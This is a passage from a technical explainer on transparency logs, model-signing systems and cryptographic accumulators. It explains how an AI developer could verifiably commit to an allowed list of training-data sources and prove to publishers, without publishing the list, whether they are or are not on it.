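1. It authenticates whoever is submitting the statement, who need not be the issuer.
2. It verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the header has the required fields.
3. It applies its *registration policy*, the set of extra conditions that it places on entries.
4. It adds the statement to the log.
5. It returns a receipt, either immediately or later.

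Under SCITT, the service must add the statement to the log before it releases the receipt. The developer therefore gets proof of inclusion, whereas a Certificate Transparency log would first return only a promise to add the entry.

A registration policy for allowed lists could require every header to contain a version number, a starting date and the hash of the previous version. The service would then refuse a version 2 with no link to version 1. But the standard also permits a policy that accepts every authenticated submission, and under that policy a receipt shows little more than that the issuer's signature was valid. Readers need to know which policy applied before they rely on a receipt.

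For this reason the service must log its policies as signed statements, along with its *trust anchors*, the root certificates or identity providers it relies on to check signatures. It must apply the policy it logged most recently and give auditors enough information to repeat its checks. If the operator wanted to favour the developer by accepting a version 2 without the link to version 1, it would have to log a looser policy first, where a monitor could see it, or break its logged policy, which an auditor could discover by repeating the check.

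The first policy needs special treatment because no earlier policy exists to govern it. The operator can build it into the software, accept a first statement without checks, or set it through a separate management interface. The IETF prefers methods that rely entirely on registered statements, because auditors can check them without special knowledge of the software.

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942; Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the format of the receipt. A receipt of inclusion contains the size of the log, the entry's position, the hashes on the path to the root and the service's signature. In the RFC's examples, the receipt omits the root, so the publisher has to compute it from the developer's statement and the path, then check the signature against the result. If the receipt supplied the root, carelessly written software might verify the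 signature without checking that the statement led to that root.

The publisher can do all this offline if it already has the service's public key. This also protects its privacy, because asking the service for a proof would reveal which company it is investigating. A receipt does disclose the size of the log. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that holds only breach notices, where each receipt would reveal how many breaches came before. If a log held only one developer's lists and policies, this leak would help the publisher, who could compare the number of entries with the number of versions the developer had admitted to.

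### False and selective statements

A receipt, like a signature, shows who made a statement but not that it is true. If a registered list contains an error, the developer can register a correction under the same issuer and subject, and readers can then see both the original list and the correction.

The IETF also acknowledges that issuers can refuse to register statements or register only some of them. Its remedy is for readers to reject any signed statement that lacks a receipt from a service they trust. Browsers can enforce such a rule for certificates because a website needs its visitors' browsers to accept its certificate. No software enforces it for allowed lists, so a large customer would have to require receipts by contract, or a regulator would have to mandate them. Even then, the rule would not expose sources that the developer used in secret.

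The developer could also be selective through naming. As the issuer, it chooses the subject, so it could register one version 1 under "allowed sources for system A" and a conflicting version 1 under "training inputs for system A". A monitor searching only for the first subject would miss the second list. The developer should publish the exact subject before it registers anything, and monitors should also search by issuer.

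SCITT requires the log to be append-only and to show everyone the same sequence of entries, but each service can choose how to ensure this, whether with trusted hardware, consensus between several machines or cryptographic proofs. As an exception to the append-only rule, a service whose receipt-signing key is stolen can roll the log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. An honest developer could lose a valid entry this way, which is another reason to register the list with more than one service.

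### Sigstore's signing flow

Sigstore, which followed the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, is the most mature public system for signing software and logging the signatures. It tries to remove the main obstacle to ordinary signatures, the need for developers to look after a private key for years. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with long-lived keys, but studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. The Python Package Index, the main repository of Python software, dropped support for a similar scheme after few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified.

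With Sigstore, the developer needs a private key only for a few minutes:

1. Its software creates a new key pair.
2. An employee logs in with an approved identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the employee's account. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes.
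4. The software signs the hash of the file, which could be a model or an allowed list.
5. It sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
6. Rekor adds the entry and returns an inclusion proof.

The developer can now discard the private key and publish the signature, certificate and inclusion proof with the file. Anyone can verify this bundle long after the certificate has expired, but only if they can trust the log's record of when the file was signed, which is a question of trusted timestamping.

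The certificate names an account, so readers have to know which account to expect. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command for verifying a model requires both the signer's identity and the identity provider. If the publisher skipped this check, it could accept a list validly signed by a stranger. The developer should announce in advance which account signs its lists, preferably a company account, since employees leave.

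RFC 9162 is more cautious than Google about how much protection the log gives, and its caution seems better founded. When Google (2025) announced version 1.0 of a library for signing models, it wrote that Sigstore's log makes split views impossible, so every user would get the same model. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that verification happens entirely offline. The user therefore sees only the log state supplied with the file and can't tell from it whether the operator has signed a conflicting one for somebody else. Google's claim would hold if independent witnesses had signed that state or if monitors reliably compared the log states they saw.

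### What signing costs

An allowed list with 300 entries takes almost no time to hash, so the developer would spend most of the signing time waiting for Rekor. Models and datasets are much larger. Meiklejohn and colleagues signed nine open models on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. Their software splits large files into pieces of 1 GB, hashes the pieces separately and then hashes the list of results. These are the average times over five runs for five of the models:

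| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (seconds) | Extra time for signing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| gemma-7b | 48 | 1.73 | 0.50 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 | 157.26 | 0.71 |
| falcon-180B | 334 | 266.03 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,940.62 | 0.61 |

Llama-3.1-405B took just over 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing. Signing added less than a second for every model, mostly for the call to Rekor. Checking the signature and the log entry took about 6 milliseconds, although the person checking also has to hash the model.

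The times for the small models are probably too low. Mixtral-8x22B is about five times the size of gemma-7b but took 91 times as long to hash. The machine's memory could hold the smaller model, so the software could read it from there, but it had to read much of the larger one from disk. Disk speed limits how fast large files can be hashed, so another hash function would make little difference. Even so, hashing takes a modest amount of time compared with other routine work on such files. Saving a 1-terabyte file took 69 minutes in the same tests, and hashing it took about 13.

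The Llama figures work out to about 1.2 GB per second. At that rate, one such machine would take about a day to hash 100 terabytes of training data as the developer's suppliers delivered it, and dividing the work among several machines would take less time. Anyone checking the hashes later would have to repeat the work.

### Adoption by model hubs

Model hubs, the sites where people download models, have begun to adopt signatures, but examples of hubs adopting public logs are harder to find. Many hubs now share the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) Model Signing format. The signer lists the model's files with a hash for each and signs the whole list, using Sigstore, a company's own certificates, self-signed certificates or a bare key (OpenSSF, 2025). A model can therefore have a valid signature in this format without appearing in any public log.

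NVIDIA's catalogue, NGC, is the clearest example. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes there since March 2025, and its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes NGC as the first major hub to offer such signatures. Customers download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run a program to verify the signature. The instructions in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* include no step that consults a transparency log, even though the signature file's name ends in ".sigstore". The check can detect changes made to the model after NVIDIA signed it but, like any check of a signature alone, it would miss a special version signed for one customer.

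OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle signs each model automatically when its author uploads it, using the author's Kaggle account, and records the signing in Sigstore's log. Authors don't have to change how they work, which could avoid the poor take-up seen at Hugging Face. But Kaggle would also sign a model that a thief uploaded from a stolen account. The risk is real, since Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. The account's owner would have to monitor the log to find the false entry.

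These systems show who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since, but they do not record which sources went into it. The OpenSSF format reserves space for extra fields, and NVIDIA suggests using it for details such as the training configuration. A developer could put the hash of its allowed list there, so that anyone who downloaded the model could see which version of the list the developer claims to have followed.

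## Proving that a source is or is not on the list

Once version 1 of the list is in a log, the developer can't replace it unnoticed. The publisher with the paywalled archive still needs to know whether it is on that list. Harbour Press is on the list, so the developer can give Harbour Press an inclusion proof. To prove that the publisher with the paywalled archive is not on the list, the developer has to arrange the entries differently or use another kind of commitment.

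### Why a log cannot prove absence cheaply

A transparency log adds each new entry at the end, so an entry's position shows only when it arrived, and the publisher's name could be anywhere. Each proof covers only one position, so to confirm that its name is absent from a log of a million entries, the publisher has to read them all.

Sorting the entries by name would make lookups efficient but consistency proofs large, as Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and colleagues explain in *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* (2019). If entries are stored in order of arrival, new ones go on the right of the tree and leave the older subtrees intact, so a few hashes can show that the old entries haven't changed. In a sorted tree, new entries fall among the old ones and change hashes throughout. When Tomescu and colleagues doubled a sorted tree from 2¹⁹ to 2²⁰ entries, the proof that the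 old entries had survived was 32 MiB. An operator could keep one tree of each kind, but then somebody would have to check that both held the same entries.

The developer with 300 providers can avoid this dilemma by building a separate sorted tree for each version of its list and registering only the tree's root in the log. The log shows that nobody has replaced version 1, and the sorted tree shows which providers that version includes. The sorted trees for versions 1 and 2 don't need a consistency proof between them, because version 2 is supposed to drop a provider.

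### Sorted and sparse Merkle trees

In a sorted Merkle tree, the entries are ordered by identifier. Suppose the publisher's identifier would fall between entries 141 and 142. To prove that the publisher is not on the list, the developer sends both entries with their inclusion proofs, and the publisher checks that the positions are consecutive and that its identifier belongs between them. The two proofs contain at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. The entries reveal two of the listed providers, which matters if the list is confidential.

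This works only if the whole tree is sorted. A dishonest developer could insert the publisher out of order at position 250. Entries 141 and 142 would still be adjacent, so the developer could prove to the publisher that it was absent and to a court that it was present. An auditor with the full list would notice, but the publisher would not.

A *sparse Merkle tree* has 2²⁵⁶ positions, one for every possible SHA-256 hash, and an identifier's entry can go only in the position that matches the identifier's hash. Almost all the positions are empty, and the developer never has to build the whole tree because all empty subtrees of the same height have the same hash. To prove that the publisher is absent, the developer supplies the path from the publisher's position to the root, with the value for "empty" at the bottom. Proving both presence and absence under the same root would require two different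 values in one position, and therefore two inputs with the same hash.

The path has 256 levels, but in a tree with 300 entries only about nine of the neighbouring hashes on a typical path come from non-empty subtrees. The developer can send those hashes and 32 bytes that mark the other levels as empty, about 310 bytes in total. The publisher computes 256 hashes to check the proof, which takes an ordinary computer less than a millisecond.

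Some designs leave out the empty branches. *MHOT* (2026) describes a tree for recording the state of a blockchain. A search for a missing key in this tree can end at a leaf that belongs to a different key, and the proof of absence then shows that leaf. To forge such a proof, an attacker would again have to find two inputs with the same hash.

### Accumulators since 1993

Benaloh and de Mare introduced accumulators at a 1993 conference and published the idea in *One-way Accumulators* (1994). In one of their examples, people at a cryptography conference want to be able to recognise each other later. They could all carry a membership list or trust a secretary to sign identity cards, but a corrupt secretary could sign cards for strangers. With an accumulator, each person keeps only a personal entry and one short value. Benaloh and de Mare also proposed using accumulators to timestamp documents.

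Their method uses a function h that combines a running value x with a new entry y. The order of the entries doesn't affect the result:

h(h(x, y₁), y₂) = h(h(x, y₂), y₁).

A member can therefore store the combined value for everybody else, add its own entry last and get the published value for the whole group. To pass as a member, a stranger would have to find a value that gives the same result when combined with the stranger's entry, and a suitable h makes that infeasible. Merkle's tree had already solved the same problem, but each member had to store more hashes as the group grew, whereas with an accumulator the amount each member stores stays constant.

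*Cryptographic Accumulators*, by Barthoulot, Blazy and Canard, gives a modern definition of an accumulator scheme as a set of algorithms that generate the parameters, turn a set into a short value, produce membership proofs and check them. The scheme is *correct* if every honestly generated proof passes. It is *collision resistant* if nobody can feasibly produce a passing membership proof for something outside the set. *An Overview of Cryptographic Accumulators*, by Ozcelik, Medury and colleagues (2021), adds that a *universal* accumulator can also prove absence and a *dynamic* one allows efficient additions and removals. It also classifies Merkle trees as accumulators, but the designs below use algebra instead of trees of hashes.

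### RSA accumulators

The security of the original construction depends on the RSA problem, which also underlies a widely used signature scheme. The construction uses a large number N, which is the product of two secret primes, and a starting number g. The developer assigns a different prime to each provider and raises g to the product of these primes. The accumulator value A is the remainder when the result is divided by N, written "mod N".

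Here is an example with numbers small enough to check by hand or with a calculator. Let N = 253 and g = 4, and suppose the list has only three providers, with the primes 3, 7 and 13. Their product is 273, so

A = 4²⁷³ mod 253 = 174.

To prove that provider 7 is on the list, the developer leaves out the 7 and computes the membership proof, 4^(3 × 13) mod 253 = 25. Anyone can raise it to the seventh power and confirm that 25⁷ mod 253 = 174.

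The proof of absence comes from Li, Li and Xue (2007), in *Universal Accumulators with Efficient Nonmembership Proofs*. Suppose the publisher has the prime 19. Because 19 doesn't divide 273, the developer can find whole-number multiples of the two that differ by exactly 1:

11 × 273 − 158 × 19 = 1.

The extended Euclidean algorithm, a standard method for finding greatest common divisors, gives these multipliers quickly. The developer sends the publisher two numbers, 11 and 192, where 192 is 4⁻¹⁵⁸ mod 253. The publisher then does the following:

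1. It computes 174¹¹ mod 253 = 185.
2. It computes 192¹⁹ mod 253 = 119.
3. It multiplies the results and takes the remainder, 185 × 119 mod 253 = 4, which is g.

The calculation works because 174¹¹ equals 4 to the power 3,003 and 192¹⁹ equals 4 to the power −3,002, so their product is 4¹. The developer cannot do this for a listed provider such as 7, because adding or subtracting multiples of 273 and 7 always gives a multiple of 7, which can never equal 1.

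The entries must be prime because composite numbers allow false proofs. With the same three providers, 4¹³ mod 253 = 108, and 108²¹ mod 253 = 174. If 21 were a permitted entry, 108 would pass as proof that it was on the list, although nobody had added it. Benaloh and de Mare knew of this trick, and Barić and Pfitzmann proposed a version restricted to primes in 1997. The developer must therefore publish a rule that turns each identifier into a prime. For example, it could hash the identifier with a counter and increase the counter until the result is prime. With 256-bit hashes, this takes about 177 tries on average.

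The example is insecure because anyone can factor 253 into 11 × 23. Someone who knows the factors can forge a membership proof for the unlisted provider 19. The powers of 4 repeat after (11 − 1)/2 × (23 − 1)/2 = 55 steps, and 19 × 29 is one more than a multiple of 55, so raising A to the power 29 undoes raising a number to the power 19. The forged proof is 174²⁹ mod 253 = 170, which passes the check because 170¹⁹ mod 253 = 174. Because N is so small, an attacker could also find 170 without the factors by trying every number below 253.

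Benaloh and de Mare thought that a 220-digit N would be enough for about 20 million entries. Researchers factored a 250-digit number of this kind in 2020. RSA-2048, a common choice today, uses a 617-digit N. A membership proof is one number of that size, or 256 bytes. A proof of absence needs a second number, the 11 in the example, which adds up to 32 bytes if the primes have 256 bits, for a total of up to 288 bytes.

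### Pairing-based accumulators

Nguyen proposed a more compact design in 2005. It works in a group of points on an elliptic curve, where it is easy to raise a generator g to the power x but infeasible to recover x from the result. A *pairing* is a function e that lets a checker multiply two such hidden exponents once:

e(gᵃ, gᵇ) = e(g, g)ᵃᵇ.

Someone must first choose a secret number τ, publish g raised to the powers τ, τ², τ³ and so on, and then destroy τ. The number of published powers limits the size of the set.

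The cryptography blog Decentralized Thoughts explains how such an accumulator represents a set as a polynomial. For the providers 3, 7 and 13, the polynomial is

α(X) = (X − 3)(X − 7)(X − 13) = X³ − 23X² + 151X − 273.

The accumulator value is g raised to the power α(τ). The developer can compute it from the published powers without knowing τ.

The membership proof for 7 is g raised to the value at τ of the remaining factors, (X − 3)(X − 13). The checker uses the pairing to multiply by (τ − 7) and compares the result with the accumulator. For the publisher's 19, the polynomial gives α(19) = 16 × 12 × 6 = 1,152. Since this isn't zero, division by (X − 19) leaves a remainder:

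α(X) = (X² − 4X + 75)(X − 19) + 1,152.

The proof of absence consists of the remainder, 1,152, and a commitment to the quotient, X² − 4X + 75. The publisher checks that the equation holds at τ and that the remainder isn't zero. In practice, the identifiers would be hashes of about 256 bits.

A membership proof can be as small as 32 bytes, although curves with a wider safety margin need about 48. Adding a provider takes more work than with RSA, because the developer has to recompute the accumulator from the whole polynomial.

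This design can also prove relations between sets. Suppose a trade association keeps a list of 4,000 publishers that refuse to let AI developers use their work. If the developer's list and the association's have no name in common, the developer can prove it with two group elements, however long the lists are. The proof uses polynomials u and v such that u × α₁ + v × α₂ = 1, where α₁ and α₂ represent the two lists. Such polynomials exist only if the lists don't overlap. With a Merkle tree, the developer would have to prove separately that each of the 4,000 publishers is absent from its list. The association must compute the accumulator value for its own list, because otherwise the developer could leave out publishers that appear on both.

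*Batching, Aggregation, and Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Srinivasan, Karantaidou and colleagues, 2022) shows how to combine many proofs of absence into one proof of constant size. A short proof can still be slow to check. *Accumulators in (and Beyond) Generic Groups* shows that, for a broad class of RSA and pairing-based designs, the work of checking several membership claims together grows with the number of claims. Designers can avoid this limit with an interactive protocol, or with the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which replaces the checker's random questions with the output of a hash function.

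### Append-only authenticated dictionaries

All these designs prove facts about one fixed list. A public log that thousands of developers used would pose a harder problem. A publisher might want to look up its name and receive every entry that mentions it, with proof that the operator has left none out and never deletes any. Tomescu and colleagues designed the *append-only authenticated dictionary* to provide short proofs of both. It uses pairing-based accumulators and a single operator whom nobody has to trust.

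There are far too many possible missing names for the operator to prepare a proof of absence for each, so Tomescu and colleagues group them by how they begin. Suppose names have three bits and the log contains only 001 and 100. Every missing name then starts with 01, 11, 000 or 101, which are the shortest beginnings that neither entry shares. For example, 010 and 011 both start with 01.

To prove that 011 is absent, the operator shows that its prefix 01 is in an accumulated set of unused prefixes. The operator also proves that this set shares no members with the set of prefixes in use. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could put the same prefix in both.

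To let the log grow, the operator keeps several trees of different sizes and merges any two that reach the same size. A subset proof links each old tree to the one that absorbed it. Someone who saved an earlier state of the log can follow these links to confirm that every old entry is still there.

Tomescu and colleagues tested a version for dictionaries in which each key can have several values. They ran it on a cloud machine with 64 virtual processors and 488 GiB of memory.

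| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proof that a log of 2¹⁹ − 1 entries grew to 2²⁰ − 1 without losing any | 3.5 KiB, checked in 45 milliseconds |
| Lookup of a key with 32 values among a million entries | About 95 KiB, checked in 2.5 seconds |
| Average time to add an entry | 5.75 seconds, or 0.76 seconds in batches of 8,192 |
| Memory for the lookup test with 2²⁰ − 1 entries | 263 GiB |

Addition times varied widely around the average. Some additions took 25 milliseconds, but one that triggered a large merge could take an hour and a half. The proof of growth was thousands of times smaller than a sorted tree's 32 MiB, but lookup proofs were over 150 times larger than a sorted tree's 640 bytes. The design also requires a trusted setup and an unusually strong cryptographic assumption. Tomescu and colleagues concluded that it was not yet practical.

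Website owners could benefit from the dictionary designed by Tomescu and colleagues if adding entries took fewer resources. At 2019 rates, an owner monitoring a Certificate Transparency log independently would have had to download about 1.5 GB a day. Tomescu and colleagues estimate that checking their dictionary would take 47 KiB, even with a billion entries. The developer with 300 providers registers only a few versions a year, so it has little reason to accept the dictionary's resource demands.

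### Preventing a dishonest setup

RSA and pairing-based accumulators require trust in the people who set them up. If the developer generates N and keeps its factors, it can forge a membership proof for any source, as in the example with 19. Someone who keeps τ can do the same with a pairing-based accumulator. Barthoulot and colleagues therefore treat the honesty of the setup as part of the security model. Most security proofs assume that a trusted party generates the parameters and then discards the secret.

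The developer should not generate the parameters, because it has an interest in the result. Benaloh and de Mare suggested using an outside supplier, a special-purpose device or a joint computation by the participants. *Distributed Security* (2026) also describes joint computation as a way to reduce the need for trust. In pairing-based schemes, one honest participant is enough, because all of them would have to collude to recover the secret τ. Six participants held such a ceremony for the cryptocurrency Zcash in 2016, and nearly 200 took part in another in 2018. Many developers can reuse the same parameters, so they don't each need a ceremony.

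### What a dishonest developer could still do

Even if the setup is honest, the developer still computes the accumulator value. Standard security definitions often assume that this value is honest too, as Campanelli, Hall-Andersen and Kamp point out in *Curve Forests*. That assumption is reasonable for a blockchain, where all participants can watch the updates, but not for a developer under suspicion. An audit therefore needs *undeniability*, which means that nobody can produce valid proofs of both membership and absence for the same source.

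RSA accumulators have this property if the setup hides the factors of N and also chooses g at random. Suppose the developer publishes any value A it likes, and has both a membership proof w and a proof of absence (a, B) for the prime x. The two checks require that, mod N,

wˣ = A and Aᵃ × Bˣ = g.

Substituting the first into the second gives (wᵃ × B)ˣ = g, so the developer would have found an xth root of g, which is infeasible without the factors of N. This argument fails if the developer can choose g, because it could pick any number and set g to that number's xth power.

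The scheme by Li and colleagues relies on a manager to update the accumulator correctly. A developer could announce that version 2 drops one provider and adds two, but publish a value that reflects different changes. Camacho, Hevia and colleagues raise this concern in *Strong Accumulators from Collision-Resistant Hashing* (2012) and use hash functions to build accumulators that don't depend on a trusted manager.

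A developer could also pad the list by secretly including every publisher it might ever be caught using, then produce a membership proof when one of them complained. It couldn't then give those publishers proofs of absence, so a refusal to answer should arouse suspicion. The size of an RSA accumulator value wouldn't reveal the padding, because it is the same for 300 providers as for three million. The length of a Merkle proof hints at the number of entries, but doesn't guarantee that a complete list exists behind the root. An auditor should therefore obtain the full list in confidence, count the entries and recompute the published value.

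### Updates and out-of-date proofs

When the list changes, old proofs no longer match the new accumulator value. Suppose the developer adds a provider with the prime 17 to the small RSA example. The accumulator becomes 174¹⁷ mod 253 = 213. Provider 7's old proof fails because it gives 25⁷ mod 253 = 174. Provider 7 can update its proof by raising it to the 17th power, which gives 25¹⁷ mod 253 = 64. The updated proof matches the new accumulator value because 64⁷ mod 253 = 213.

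Every other provider has to make a similar change. Ozcelik and colleagues consider this the main drawback of constant-size proofs, because one addition or removal requires updating all the proofs in circulation. Proofs of absence can be harder to keep current. According to *A Fully Dynamic Universal Accumulator*, the scheme by Li and colleagues has no efficient way to prove the absence of a newly deleted element or one that appears for the first time. With 300 providers, the developer can simply recompute everything. Merkle proofs also go out of date, since changing an entry alters the hashes above it.

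Out-of-date proofs are less of a problem in an audit of past training. The publisher is asking about the spring training run, so it needs a proof against version 1, and that proof remains valid after the developer adopts version 2. The publisher must take the accumulator value from the log entry for version 1. If it relied on a value in the developer's reply, it could check a valid proof against the wrong version.

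### Proof sizes and quantum computers

The table compares the four designs for fixed lists. It assumes 2048-bit RSA and a curve with 48-byte points.

| | Sorted Merkle tree | Sparse Merkle tree | RSA | Pairing-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, 300 providers | At most 288 bytes | About 310 bytes | 256 bytes | 48 bytes |
| Membership, 40 million files | At most 832 bytes | About 850 bytes | 256 bytes | 48 bytes |
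| Absence, 300 providers | At most 576 bytes, plus two entries | About 310 bytes | 288 bytes | 80 bytes |
| Secret to destroy after setup | None | None | Factors of N | τ |
| Work to add one provider | Rebuild part or all of the tree | Recompute one path | One exponentiation | Recompute the accumulator |
| Security against quantum computers | Expected to hold | Expected to hold | Broken | Broken |

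For 300 providers, switching from a Merkle tree to an RSA accumulator saves at most 32 bytes per membership proof. A pairing-based proof saves 240 bytes, which is still a trivial amount of data. Smaller proofs can also take longer to check. *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (Christ, Korten and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark with 1,024 entries in which checking a Merkle proof was 400 times faster than checking a constant-size proof from an algebraic scheme.

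Christ and colleagues investigated whether some cleverer design could keep the advantages of hashing but need fewer hash computations per check. They proved that, for large sets, no such design can do better than a Merkle tree by more than a constant factor. The best Merkle trees for this purpose have many branches at each node, where an ordinary one has two. The theorem depends on these assumptions:

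- The scheme uses the hash function only as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a random but fixed answer to each input.
- The checker is deterministic, so it makes no random choices.
- The scheme is secure against attackers who make a polynomial number of hash queries, however much other computation they do.
- The commitment is much smaller than the set. Its length is at most proportional to n^ε for some fixed ε below 1, where n is the number of entries.
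- The number of entries is large enough compared with the length of the hash.

Under these conditions, the checker needs at least on the order of log n ÷ log θ hash computations, where θ is the length in bits of the hash function's input. The result covers accumulators and *vector commitments*, which fix a value at each numbered position. It counts hash computations and does not directly measure bytes or seconds. RSA and pairing-based accumulators are not subject to this limit because their security comes from algebra.

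The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a sender commits to n random bits and sends the commitment with a small selection of hash inputs. If each check needed too few hash computations, the recipient could use this message to reconstruct a proof for every bit, and so recover all n bits from a message shorter than n bits, which no method can do for random data. OpenAI's Astra model proved a key lemma, which allowed Christ and colleagues to extend an earlier, weaker version of the result.

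The theorem sets no useful limit for a list of 300 entries. With 512-bit inputs, 256-bit hashes and a 256-bit commitment, its inequality excludes a check that uses a single hash computation only when the list exceeds about 786,000 entries. For 40 million files it excludes one computation but not two, while an ordinary Merkle tree needs about 27. The theorem therefore describes how the required number of hash computations grows with the list, and there may still be room for improvement at practical sizes.

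Quantum computers are a more concrete reason to prefer hashing. A powerful enough one could factor N or recover τ from the published parameters. A dispute over training data may arise years later, when someone might have such a computer and could forge a membership proof for a list from 2026. If the developer also registered an ordinary hash of the full list, an auditor with the list can expose the forgery.

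Lattice-based accumulators should resist quantum attacks, but their proofs may not stay a constant size. For instance, the accumulator in *Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025) is a tree whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of entries.

### When to publish the list and when to use an accumulator

If the list isn't confidential, the developer should publish it. A Legal Entity Identifier has 20 characters, so 300 of them take up 6,000 bytes. Ozcelik and colleagues also observe that a program can quickly load and search a list of a few hundred entries. The publisher can look for its own name and compare the list's hash with the one in the log. Publishing the list requires no special setup and exposes any padding or entries in the wrong order. If the list is confidential, a sparse Merkle tree is a reasonable starting point,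 but it needs extra protection to hide the other entries.

Accumulators become more attractive as the set and the number of proofs grow. In a 2018 talk, Bünz, Fisch and Boneh proposed them as a replacement for Merkle trees in Bitcoin, which then had about 60 million unspent transaction outputs. They can also save space when a proof has to be embedded in another document. *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (2025) uses an elliptic-curve accumulator in digital credentials so that the holder can prove some claims without revealing the rest.

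The developer would have the strongest reason to use an accumulator if the list contained 40 million individual files. If an auditor sampled 10,000 of them and wanted proof that all were listed, separate Merkle proofs would take up to 8.3 MB, though the developer could reduce this by leaving out repeated hashes. A single RSA proof for the whole sample would take 256 bytes, because one number can prove membership for several files at once. In the earlier example, the number that seemed to prove membership for 21 also proves it for 3 and 7 together. But with 256-bit primes, computing the accumulator for 40 million files would require about ten billion modular multiplications, which would take hours, and computing the proof for the sample would take almost as long.

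## Proving facts about a list without publishing it

The developer may want to keep version 1 secret because a rival could use it to approach the same publishers. Suppose the developer puts only the root of a Merkle tree in the public log and sends Harbour Press an inclusion proof. The proof contains hashes of other entries, and Harbour Press may be able to work out who else is on the list from them.

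### Guessing names from their hashes

As with a hash of the whole list, someone can recover a single entry from its hash by guessing. The lowest hash in the proof belongs to the entry next to Harbour Press. If it is a plain hash of a Legal Entity Identifier, Harbour Press can download the public register of these codes, hash a few million of them in seconds and find the match. The next hash up covers two entries. With 5,000 plausible providers, there are about 12.5 million possible pairs, and trying them all also takes seconds. Harbour Press can thus identify three other providers from one proof, and providers that pool their proofs can identify many more.

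Such guessing works well against the internet's domain name system. In DNSSEC, a security extension that adds signatures to domain records, a server proves that a name doesn't exist by returning the existing names on either side of it in alphabetical order. Anyone can repeat such queries until they have every name. A later option, NSEC3, returns hashes of the names instead, but *NSEC5* (2014) points out that an attacker can collect the hashes and test likely names against them offline.

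Wander (2017), in *Measurement Survey of Server-Side DNSSEC Adoption*, did this with seven graphics cards and recovered 4.5 million of 5.7 million names in about two weeks. Some operators hash each name many times to slow attackers down, but this has little effect. The operator of .la used 150 extra rounds, and Wander still recovered 96% of its names. Success depended mostly on how many names were short and how good the dictionary was. Wander recovered only 39% of the names in Japan's .jp, presumably because the dictionary suited them less well. Someone guessing providers could build an excellent dictionary from public company registers.

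### A separate salt for each entry

The developer can stop this attack by adding a *salt*, a long random number, to each entry before hashing it:

leaf = H(salt ‖ identifier).

Each salted leaf is a commitment to one entry, of the same kind that the developer can make to the whole list. Harbour Press receives the salt for its own entry with its inclusion proof and uses it to recompute its leaf. To identify the entry next to it, it would have to guess the name and the salt together, and a 256-bit salt has far too many possible values to try.

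Each entry needs its own secret salt. NSEC3 also uses salts, but *NSEC3 Hash Breaking* (Wander, 2014) shows that all the names under an ending such as .de share one, which the operator publishes. A shared public salt prevents attackers from computing their hashes in advance, but it doesn't slow down each guess. If the developer used one secret salt for all 300 entries, Harbour Press would learn it from its own proof and could start guessing the other entries.

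### What neighbours and updates give away

Salts hide what a leaf contains, but its position can still reveal information. In a sorted tree, the developer proves that a publisher is absent by revealing entries 141 and 142, the neighboring entries between which its name would fall. Somebody could then ask about an invented name just after entry 142 and learn entry 143. By repeating this, they could list all the providers in about 300 questions.

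A proof of absence from a sparse Merkle tree can reveal that other providers are absent too, although it doesn't identify the neighbouring entries. The proof shows that certain parts of the tree are empty, and anyone can compute a provider's position because it is a plain hash of the identifier. Every candidate whose position falls in an empty part must therefore be absent. With 300 entries, a single proof would rule out about two dozen of 5,000 candidates on average.

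Plain accumulators have a similar weakness. *Oblivious Accumulators* (Baldimtsi, Karantaidou and Raghuraman) notes that the accumulator value and the proofs can leak information, but the worst leak comes from the update messages, which usually name the element added or deleted. In the small RSA example, provider 7 could update its proof only because it learned that provider 17 had joined. Someone who saved every update message would have the whole list. Even without the message, anyone who had the old value, 174, and the new one, 213, could identify the new provider by raising 174 to each candidate's prime until the result was 213.

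### Zero-knowledge sets and messaging keys

A *zero-knowledge set* is a committed set whose owner can prove that any given item is present or absent while revealing almost nothing else about the set. Micali, Rabin and Kilian introduced the idea in 2003. The version that researchers now propose for training data comes from encrypted messaging.

Services such as WhatsApp give out the public keys that people use to encrypt messages to each other. A dishonest service could give out its own key under Alice's name and read her messages. Alice could detect this if the service published its whole directory, but that would expose every other user. *SEEMless* (Chase, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) describes a directory that lets Alice check her own entry without seeing anyone else's. Parakeet, a later system of the same kind, was built for WhatsApp's two billion users.

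Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted this design to training data. They could leave out the parts that handle updates because the data behind a finished model is fixed, whereas a messaging directory changes constantly. The same simplification works for an allowed list, because the developer can make a new commitment for each version.

### A position that only the developer can compute

In this design, a *verifiable random function* (VRF) determines each entry's position. *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* (Goldberg, Papadopoulos and Vcelak, 2017) describes it as a public-key version of a keyed hash. Only the holder of the private key can compute the result, but anyone with the public key can check it. A rival can't work out where Harbour Press would be in the tree, and so can't tell whether that position is empty.

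Like pairing-based accumulators, the usual construction relies on a group with a generator g in which exponents are infeasible to recover. The developer chooses a secret number k and publishes K = gᵏ. A hash function H₁ turns the identifier x into a group element h, and the VRF value is

y = hᵏ.

The developer then has to prove that it used the right k without revealing it. It picks a random number r and computes

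s = H₂(x, y, gʳ, hʳ) and t = r − k × s,

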